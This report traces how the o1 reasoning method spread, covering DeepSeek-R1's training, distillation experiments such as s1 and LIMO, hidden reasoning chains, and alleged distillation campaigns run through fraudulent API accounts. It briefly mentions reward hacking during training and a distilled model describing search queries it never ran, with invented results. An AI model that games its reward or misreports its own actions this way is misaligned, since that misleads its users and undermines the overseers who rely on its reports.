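Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, argued in late 2024 that OpenAI had leaked enough to narrow down how o1 could work. From the announcement, he concluded that o1 reasoned within a single chain of thought, learned through reinforcement learning and needed relatively few human labels. OpenAI's researchers had also said that the model discovered backtracking and error correction by itself, so he thought they probably had not built in these behaviors deliberately. That left a small number of components and a limited number of ways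 to combine them. He expected developers of open-weight models to catch up, and thought some might already have done so.

His analysis still included four broad explanations, among them process rewards and tree search, and he acknowledged that much of the difficulty lay in details he had left out. His argument also relied on the exact wording of publicity material. The published chains of thought make it more credible because they plainly show a model correcting itself, and that evidence doesn't depend on how the publicity was worded.

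Anthropic released a reasoning model about five months after OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI estimates that the training run alone could have taken three of those months, which would leave two to assemble a team, choose an approach, fix problems and test the product. The timing is therefore compatible with Hoogland's view that OpenAI had effectively given away the formula. It is also compatible with Anthropic having started earlier, or having learned very little from the announcement.

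Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given a different account, based on an unnamed source he considers credible. According to this source, OpenAI had the advances behind o1 for some time before the release, and its employees thought that other leading companies had made similar ones, but those companies were well behind. Greenblatt concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well, despite press reports and rumours, and that the release helped competitors much more than OpenAI had expected.

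In his view, the information in the release helped competitors, but they learned more from using the model than from reading the blog post. They also had a new reason to copy OpenAI's results. Before September 2024 they had not tried very hard, because they were not sure how good the results were or how much they mattered.

This is second-hand testimony from one anonymous person and is hard to check from outside the companies, but it fits the public record reasonably well. Reports that OpenAI had a model with unusual mathematical ability, called Q*, appeared in November 2023. Ten months later, no competitor had released anything like o1. Rumours alone had evidently not been enough, but several companies moved quickly once they could try the model. Lambert's initial mistake also supports Greenblatt on one point, since a specialist who had read everything OpenAI published still misjudged how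 simple the method might be.

If Hoogland is right, OpenAI could have kept its lead for longer by publishing the scores without mentioning reinforcement learning or chains of thought. If Greenblatt is right, a vaguer blog post would have made little difference, and OpenAI could have kept more of its lead only by holding the model back. It might have done that if its employees had known how far behind other labs were.

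## DeepSeek-R1: independent discovery or copying?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and described the training method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so outsiders learned more about R1 on its first day than they had about o1 in four months. By the end of January, OpenAI and a White House adviser had suggested that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI could have kept its lead for longer by guarding its API more closely, but that would have changed little if DeepSeek worked out the method for itself.

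### Reasoning models after o1-preview

The table lists some of the reasoning models that other companies released in the 165 days after o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024:

| Model | Company | Release | Days after o1-preview | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | No |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 | Yes |
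| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | Yes |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | No |

DeepSeek announced that R1-Lite-Preview had scored 52.5 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, compared with 44.6 percent for o1-preview. By that measure, DeepSeek was 69 days behind OpenAI. With R1, it took 130 days to pass the 74.4 percent that OpenAI had announced for the full o1 in September. OpenAI's real lead was longer, because these counts start from public dates and it must have had o1 in private before then. DeepSeek still hadn't reached the frontier in January, since OpenAI had announced a score of 96.7 percent on the same test for o1's successor, o3, on 20 December.

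Sixty-nine days is very little time to invent a training method, write the software and train a model. The speed looks suspicious unless DeepSeek already had most of what it needed.

### The algorithm DeepSeek had already published

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the group relative policy optimization (GRPO) algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1.

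Reinforcement learning has to decide how much credit each attempt deserves. A correct answer to a question that the model nearly always gets right is worth little, while a correct answer to one it usually gets wrong is worth reinforcing strongly. PPO, the usual algorithm at the time, estimates the expected score with a second network, the critic, which is typically about as large as the model itself. Training both takes a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO needs no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group:

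A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the answer's advantage, and the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are

right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

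wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The software then adjusts the weights to make the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

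Two brakes keep a few lucky answers from changing the model too much. For each answer, the algorithm tries to maximise

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

Here r is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a right answer is not rewarded further once r passes 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

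Shao and colleagues tried GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 64 attempts at each question and cut each attempt off at 1,024 tokens. Its score on the MATH test rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. But when they allowed it many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, it did no better than before the training. The model had become more reliable at giving answers it could already find, and the researchers doubted that its fundamental abilities had improved. They also got better results by scoring every step than by scoring only the final answer, and suggested tree search as a way forward.

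DeepSeek thus had the algorithm well before o1, but its own results gave it little reason to expect that rewarding only final answers would produce a reasoning model. Those results pointed towards the more elaborate methods that outsiders later suspected OpenAI of using.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the company's own pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Developers normally begin by training such a model to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. It gave the model only a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers.

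DeepSeek rewarded the model for accuracy and for placing its reasoning between the right markers. To check accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. It avoided using a second network as a judge because, over a long training run, a model tends to find answers that the judge scores highly but that aren't good, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

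At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 in all. The run lasted 10,400 steps. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 after step 8,200, so the model could reason for at least 32 times as many tokens as in the 2024 experiments.

The January preprint reports that training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version Nature published in September, gives the final score as 77.9 percent, as does a table in the revised preprint. Longer training may explain the difference, since the Nature article reports a jump in accuracy when the limit on response length doubled. But this explanation is uncertain, because R1-Zero's scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, are the same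 in both versions. Both final AIME scores are close to o1's 74.4 percent. When R1-Zero answered each question repeatedly and only its most common answer counted, it scored 86.7 percent.

The model's behaviour changed gradually. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and DeepSeek found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in the run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. This timing is evidence against copying, because o1 used "wait" constantly in the samples OpenAI published, and a model that had learned from many such texts would probably have used it from the start.

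The run took 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, DeepSeek estimates that it cost $202,000, and that R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000. The base model cost roughly another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. These sums leave out salaries and much of the experimenting. Even so, any large AI company could have afforded many such runs in 2024, but most had lacked a reason to try one.

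### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate a few thousand long, readable chains of thought.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** It repeated the R1-Zero method and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance but made the text easier to read.
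3. **Training on selected answers.** The stage 2 model answered a large set of questions several times, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained V3-Base afresh on the whole collection.
4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** For reasoning, DeepSeek kept the rules that check answers. For other requests, it used networks trained to predict which answers are helpful and safe. It used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more led to reward hacking.

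Guo and colleagues tested the model after each training stage. One of the tests, AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
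| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The four stages raised the AIME 2024 score only about two points above R1-Zero's. They mainly made the model more useful and better at programming.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released on 17 December. R1 was level in competition mathematics (79.8 against 79.2 percent on AIME 2024), slightly behind on the expert science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5 against 75.7), and well behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (30.1 against 47.0). R1 might have seen some of the older questions in its training data, so DeepSeek also tried the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model. R1 got 75 percent and o1 got 80. The small gap suggests that R1 could solve problems it had not seen before.

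### The accusations of January 2025

In the last week of January, OpenAI told reporters it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. Press reports said Microsoft's security researchers had seen accounts they believed were linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said on television that there was substantial evidence of distillation. None of them published their evidence. OpenAI and others made more detailed accusations against Chinese companies in 2026, but these mostly concern later models.

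The accusation could mean that DeepSeek used text from OpenAI's models somewhere in its work, for instance to teach a chatbot to write polite emails, or that it taught R1 to reason by training it on o1's reasoning. Heavy use of OpenAI's API would be good evidence for the first but weak evidence for the second, because OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought. Someone might have found prompts that exposed it, but collecting hundreds of thousands of full chains that way would have been difficult.

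DeepSeek answered the second claim during Nature's peer review of the R1 paper, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. AI companies rarely let outside scientists examine their work before publication, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that DeepSeek's rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. But it is still the company's own statement, and the referees could not inspect all the training data. DeepSeek published only samples of the data, and a critic of the paper notes in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text describes the data in a single sentence.

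DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base, R1's base model, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them deliberately. These answers may have improved the base model in general, but they can't have taught it o1's way of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The model's score of 15.6 percent on the AIME before reinforcement learning also suggests that it had not yet learned to reason at length.

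The cold-start examples are a better reason for suspicion. The January preprint says that DeepSeek explored several ways of collecting them, including prompting unnamed models to write detailed answers with reflection and verification. According to the revised version, R1-Zero answered thousands of questions, DeepSeek kept the correct and readable attempts, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, following examples that human annotators had prepared. People then checked the results.

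The origin of these cold-start examples matters because they raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 percent before R1 had any reinforcement learning. If they had come from o1, DeepSeek would have gained a large shortcut. But R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent without any cold-start examples, so o1's outputs can explain R1's reasoning only if DeepSeek misdescribed how it trained R1-Zero.

### Replications without o1's outputs

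Outsiders could test the method by applying it to other models. Less than a week after R1's release, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that it had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on about 8,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The group used no worked solutions or outputs from o1. It rewarded the model by simple rules and used PPO instead of DeepSeek's GRPO. The model's score rose from 52.4 to 77.2 percent on MATH and from 16.7 to 33.3 percent on AIME 2024. The model also began to check its own work. Alibaba had released the pretrained model one week after o1-preview, too soon for o1's answers to have played much part in its training.

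DeepSeek ran a similar test on an even older Alibaba model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024. After reinforcement learning, that model beat GPT-4o on the AIME.

A larger experiment showed that the recipe was hard to reproduce from DeepSeek's paper, which described the method correctly but left out some of the details that made it work well. DeepSeek had reported 47.0 percent on AIME 2024 from reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a Qwen model of the same size with plain GRPO and reached only about 30 percent. They reached 50 percent after several changes, including loosening the limit on how much more likely an answer could become and discarding questions on which every attempt got the same score.

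In January 2025, the company Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to reproduce R1's whole training process. But its best-known results came from training smaller models on reasoning that R1 had written. Those results show how easily others could distill R1, but they are little evidence of how DeepSeek made it.

All these models were far smaller and weaker than R1. The experiments show that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can produce longer, self-correcting reasoning, but they can't rule out that training on OpenAI's outputs raised R1's scores somewhat. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who worked on Open-R1 and refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other labs' attempts suggested its recipe was probably good enough without them.

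Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 is a different kind of evidence for independent discovery. Moonshot published its report on the day R1 came out, and it described nearly the same simple method, using reinforcement learning on long chains of thought without tree search, a critic or rewards for each step. Both companies had seen o1, so their discoveries weren't fully separate, but neither could have learned the method from the other's paper.

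### How far each route explains R1

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, stolen weights played no part in R1's development. R1 has the same architecture and size as V3, which DeepSeek designed and released itself, and a thief with OpenAI's weights would not have needed to train a weaker base model from scratch.

There is also no public evidence that an employee took OpenAI's training method to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's failed experiments make this less likely. The company tried process reward models, which score each step, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. It also tried tree search like AlphaGo's, but there were too many possible continuations to search, and when DeepSeek limited them, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. A company that knew how OpenAI had trained o1 would have had less reason to spend time on either method, unless OpenAI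 had used it.

Distillation probably contributed a little to R1. The web data contained text from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek may have used more of it to train V3 to follow instructions. V3 then supplied or rewrote some of R1's training examples. Nobody can measure this effect without the full data. DeepSeek had a motive to copy if it could, because in its own tests a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, against 47.0 percent for one trained by reinforcement learning alone. But reinforcement learning worked far better on V3-Base, a much larger model, and OpenAI did not sell access to o1's reasoning.

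DeepSeek's own research therefore best explains most of R1. The lab had published the algorithm, built the base model and worked out which rewards to use. This counts as independent discovery as defined here, even if a demonstration prompted the work.

OpenAI's demonstration of o1 probably determined when DeepSeek developed a reasoning model. DeepSeek had GRPO for seven months before o1-preview without releasing a reasoning model, then released one 69 days after it. DeepSeek's paper credits o1 as the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, which is also the largest change between DeepSeek's 2024 experiments and R1-Zero. After o1, DeepSeek knew that much longer attempts could be worth the compute, although its earlier results had been discouraging. It might have found this out anyway, and may already have been trying to when OpenAI announced o1.

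It is unclear how many months o1 saved DeepSeek, partly because R1 also depended on V3-Base. DeepSeek released that model only on 26 December 2024, and would presumably have finished it at about the same time without o1. Once it had V3-Base and GRPO, it could train R1-Zero in little more than eight days. The release of o1 therefore saved DeepSeek however long it would otherwise have taken to decide to try that training run.

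## How few examples of reasoning are enough to copy it

DeepSeek needed a very large base model and its own training method to make R1. A team with neither can train a smaller model on chains of thought that a reasoning model has written. Between November 2024 and February 2025, academic groups used this kind of distillation to get open-weight models to match o1-preview in competition mathematics, in two cases with only about a thousand examples.

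### What the student learns from each example

The usual technique is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that has finished its main training and train it further on questions paired with responses to imitate. The software shows the student a question and the beginning of the teacher's response, then checks how much probability the student gives to the token that the teacher wrote next. The error for one response is

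L = −Σ log p(next token | question, tokens so far)

where the sum covers every token in the response. Training adjusts the weights to make L smaller.

Suppose a teacher model reaches an answer, writes "Wait" and checks its work, where the student model would have stopped. If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 1 percent, the token adds −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the error. After training raises the probability to 50 percent, it adds only 0.7. The student is now much more likely to check its answer, but whether it finds a mistake still depends on how much mathematics it knows.

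A thousand chains of thought also provide more training material than one might expect, because each chain is long. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that R1's chains averaged about 6,100 tokens on a public set of problems. At that length, a thousand chains would give the student about six million predictions to learn from. R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, got only one score for each whole attempt.

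### Style without ability

Earlier attempts to copy a leading model had gone badly. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than before on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and the raters had missed many of the errors.

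Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student on about 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, its accuracy on similar questions came close to ChatGPT's. Using a larger base model helped more than adding training conversations. They concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of using imitation as a shortcut.

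By late 2024 developers had better base models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had learned far more mathematics than the models of early 2023. The teacher models had changed too. Reasoning models write out their work as well as their conclusions. A student model can reuse a way of working on new problems, but thinking for longer can't give it a fact it never learned.

### Three experiments

Qin and colleagues first tried to reproduce o1 using tree search. By 22 November 2024, 71 days after OpenAI announced o1, they had a distilled model. They distilled it from o1-mini, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning*. OpenAI hid o1-mini's chain of thought, so they prompted the model to expand the summaries it did show. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B first on ordinary solutions that another model had lengthened, and then on tens of thousands of solutions from o1-mini.

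The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, o1-preview solved 12, and the teacher solved 21. The student's one-problem lead over o1-preview means little, since a model with a 40 percent chance of solving each problem would vary by about 2.7 problems from luck alone. The group did not report the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much the distillation raised it.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would work. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which still showed its reasoning, answer them. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 examples across 50 subjects, favouring those with long chains of thought. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's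 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. That would cost about $14 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" also describes a way to make the finished model, s1-32B, think for longer. Whenever the model was about to stop, the software blocked the stop signal and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it reread the word and found three. On AIME 2024, this method raised the score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, or two more correct answers. Blocking the stop signal more than about six times brought no further gain and could send the model into a loop.

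Ye, Huang and colleagues (*LIMO*, 2025) needed only 817 examples to train the same Qwen student. They began with tens of millions of problems and kept those that strong reasoning models often failed. The solutions came from people and from several models, including R1, which DeepSeek had released weeks earlier. The researchers then selected solutions with clear steps and frequent checking.

| | Distilled o1-mini | s1-32B | LIMO |
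|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | o1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | R1, other models and people |
| Student | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Examples | Tens of thousands | 1,000 | 817 |
| Final training run | Not reported | 7 chip-hours | Not reported |
| AIME 2024 before | Not reported | 26.7% | 16.5% |
| AIME 2024 after | 43.3% | 50.0% (56.7% with added "Wait") | 57.1% |
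| MATH500 before | Not reported | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| MATH500 after | 87.2% | 92.6% (93.0% with added "Wait") | 94.8% |

The same Qwen model has two starting scores on AIME 2024 because one group gave it a single attempt at each problem and the other averaged its results over 16 attempts. The test has so few problems that the difference between s1-32B and LIMO isn't meaningful, but both improved much more than luck could explain.

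The $14 leaves out nearly everything that made s1-32B possible: Alibaba's pretraining, Google's research, the 59,000 answers from Gemini and the experiments that led to the final recipe. But a follower with a good open-weight model would have to pay only for the answers and the experiments. The s1 paper appeared about six weeks after Google released the Gemini model that served as the teacher.

### Why a thousand examples can be enough

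Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student model could already reason, because the trillions of tokens in its pretraining included a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples merely activated the ability. Ye and colleagues make the same argument. They tested it by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B, on their 817 examples. It scored 10.0 percent on AIME 2024, while the newer model trained on the same examples scored 57.1 percent. The difference must therefore come from what the models had learned before.

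Other results also suggest that students learn a way of working more than particular facts or solutions. Only 53.6 percent of the answers in s1's training examples were correct, yet the student improved. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that students trained on problems from a single field, such as geometry or number theory, did about as well on the AIME's medium-difficulty questions as students trained on a mixture. The students needed at least 500 examples, though, and long chains of thought worked better than short ones.

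Repeating a small set of examples can even work better than training on many different ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for 128 passes over the same 400 examples, and another copy for one pass over 51,200 different examples, so both processed the same total number. The copy trained on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests.

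*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) complicates this explanation. The researchers compared nine reasoning models with their base models. For each pair, they identified between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking, and looked for an internal signal that would make the base model take each kind of step. They then had the base model write the solution and used the reasoning model only to determine when to apply each signal. If the base model already had the skills, this help should make it nearly as good as the reasoning model.

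The procedure recovered about 76 percent of the improvement in models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but only 11 percent on average in models distilled from R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

This does not refute the latent-skill explanation for s1 and LIMO, because DeepSeek trained those distilled models on 800,000 examples. That many examples may well teach new habits, whereas a thousand would only bring out existing ones. The method may also be worse at detecting skills that the student uses in its teacher's style. Latent skill remains the best explanation for the small experiments, but we shouldn't assume that it also explains large-scale distillation.

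### Where copying stops working

Weaker student models gain much less. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from training on long chains of thought. Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 of R1's chains. Its score on MATH500 rose only from 71.2 to 72.2 percent, though it improved more on a harder science and mathematics test.

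Difficult problems also limit how much a model can learn from examples of reasoning. Sun and colleagues sorted the AIME 2024 questions by how well existing models did on them. Training on about a thousand examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on the medium questions from roughly 10 to 90 percent. On the hard questions, models trained on that many examples got only about 25 percent, and accuracy levelled off near 65 percent even with up to a million examples. Models that used reinforcement learning or could run code did better.

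Small errors compound over the many steps of a hard question. Sun and colleagues divided one geometry problem into four parts and gave them separately to a later version of s1-32B. Multiplying its success rates gives

1.00 × 1.00 × 0.875 × 0.375 ≈ 0.33

so it should solve the whole problem about a third of the time. It succeeded in three of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model of the same size that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, managed 87.5 percent on the part that the s1 model found hardest. Given several attempts at each question, the small-sample students could solve as many AIME problems as R1. That makes them a promising starting point for a rival's own reinforcement learning.

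Researchers disagree about how carefully the examples must be chosen. In the s1 experiments, choosing 1,000 examples at random instead of by difficulty and variety lowered the AIME score from 50.0 to 36.7 percent. Sun and colleagues found that selected and random sets differed by only about one point. They used R1 as the teacher, and their tests suggest that its reasoning chains are better training data than Gemini's, which may have made selection less important. If they are right, copying takes even less skill than the s1 and LIMO teams believed.

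Fine-tuning on reasoning examples can improve some other abilities and weaken others. LIMO, which was trained on mathematics, also improved from 48.0 to 66.7 percent on the science questions of GPQA. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a general Qwen model on about 10,000 examples of o1-style mathematical reasoning, half of them translations into Chinese. Its score on one Chinese factual test then fell from 69.1 to 62.7 percent, and its answers sometimes described search engine queries it hadn't run and gave invented results. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on mathematics often made models worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning, while reinforcement learning preserved those abilities. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that fine-tuning can at first improve reasoning on unfamiliar kinds of problems, then damage it if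 training continues too long.

A lab that copies also stays dependent on whoever builds the teacher models. Qin and colleagues warned about this in the same report that announced their success. They feared that groups relying on distillation would neglect the computing systems and research skills needed for the next advance, and that students would learn to write prompts instead of solving problems from first principles.

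The group's own report is good evidence for the warning. After using thousands of o1-mini's solutions to match o1-preview, the group still thought OpenAI's real breakthrough probably lay in search and in methods for using more computing power at answering time. Two months later DeepSeek got similar results without search, using a simpler method that the group had not found by copying o1-mini.

"O1 Replication Journey, Part 2" complains that other teams were distilling o1 without saying so. It scores seven attempts to reproduce o1, including the team's own, on how much each disclosed about its data, methods and results. DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview got 20 points out of 100, and Skywork o1, from the Chinese company Kunlun, got none. Outsiders in November 2024 therefore had little evidence for judging whether a lab had copied o1 or developed its method independently.

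### Whether hiding the reasoning works

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now usually show customers a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the rest. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, at Cornell Tech, tested how well this protects a model. Their main target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They reconstructed plausible chains of thought from the summaries and answers it gave to 10,000 questions, which cost $173 to collect. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on different kinds of material:

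| What Llama trained on | MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4% |
| Reconstructed chains of thought | 52.4% |
| R1's published chains of thought | 59.6% |

Hiding the reasoning prevented the simplest kind of copying, since training on the visible text made Llama much worse, but it didn't prevent copying through reconstructed reasoning. Llama would have done even better with R1's chains, which anyone can generate, and R1 is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini. A company therefore gains little by hiding its model's reasoning if another company has released an equally good model that shows its reasoning.

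Hiding a model's reasoning matters more when that model is well ahead of every open model. To imitate that situation, Zhang and colleagues replaced R1 with a much weaker open model when they built their reconstruction system. A small Qwen student then scored 31.6 percent on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. That was up from 28.3 percent with no extra training, but far below the 85.1 percent scored by its teacher, GPT-5.4 mini. The experiment used few questions and small students, so a large company could probably do better.

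Faults in the service can also expose hidden text. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) records one in August 2026 that affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, writes that in October researchers at Xint reported a flaw affecting OpenAI's hidden reasoning that could have made distillation cheaper.

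A company could instead show the reasoning but make it harder to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changed the probabilities with which the teacher picks each token, so that its reasoning chains would spoil a student's training while its answers stayed useful. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrote the chains after the teacher produced them, and found that this harmed stronger students more. Neither method would stop someone from reconstructing a chain from the answers alone.

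Secrecy disadvantages customers too, because they pay for hidden reasoning tokens but see only a summary. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are typically about a quarter as long as the reasoning. A customer who gets a wrong answer may be unable to find the step where the model went wrong.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model is safe. In July 2025 about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, called the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The technology news site TNW (2026) reported that by September 2026 people were arguing over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had weakened that ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that confused reporting could set off "a race into unmonitorability". Outsiders who see only summaries of the model's reasoning can't check for themselves.

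## The distillation campaigns attributed to six Chinese companies

A smaller model can learn to solve competition problems from a thousand good examples produced by a reasoning model. In 2026 US companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of collecting millions of examples, mostly through false accounts. In September three agencies named six companies and said distillation was the core of how those companies develop AI. If that is right, American labs could extend their lead considerably by controlling who uses their APIs. There is good evidence that the campaigns happened, but very little evidence of how much they helped the companies.

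### OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures

In January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had copied its models to make R1. On 12 February 2026, it told a US House committee in a memo that the copying was continuing. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US labs' work while training R1's successor. The News quotes OpenAI as saying that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, such as sending requests through third parties that hid their origin. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

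Eleven days later, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and Claude's response. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, which ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

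| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Long coding tasks, choosing and combining tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, which an ordinary customer with a product to maintain would be unlikely to do.

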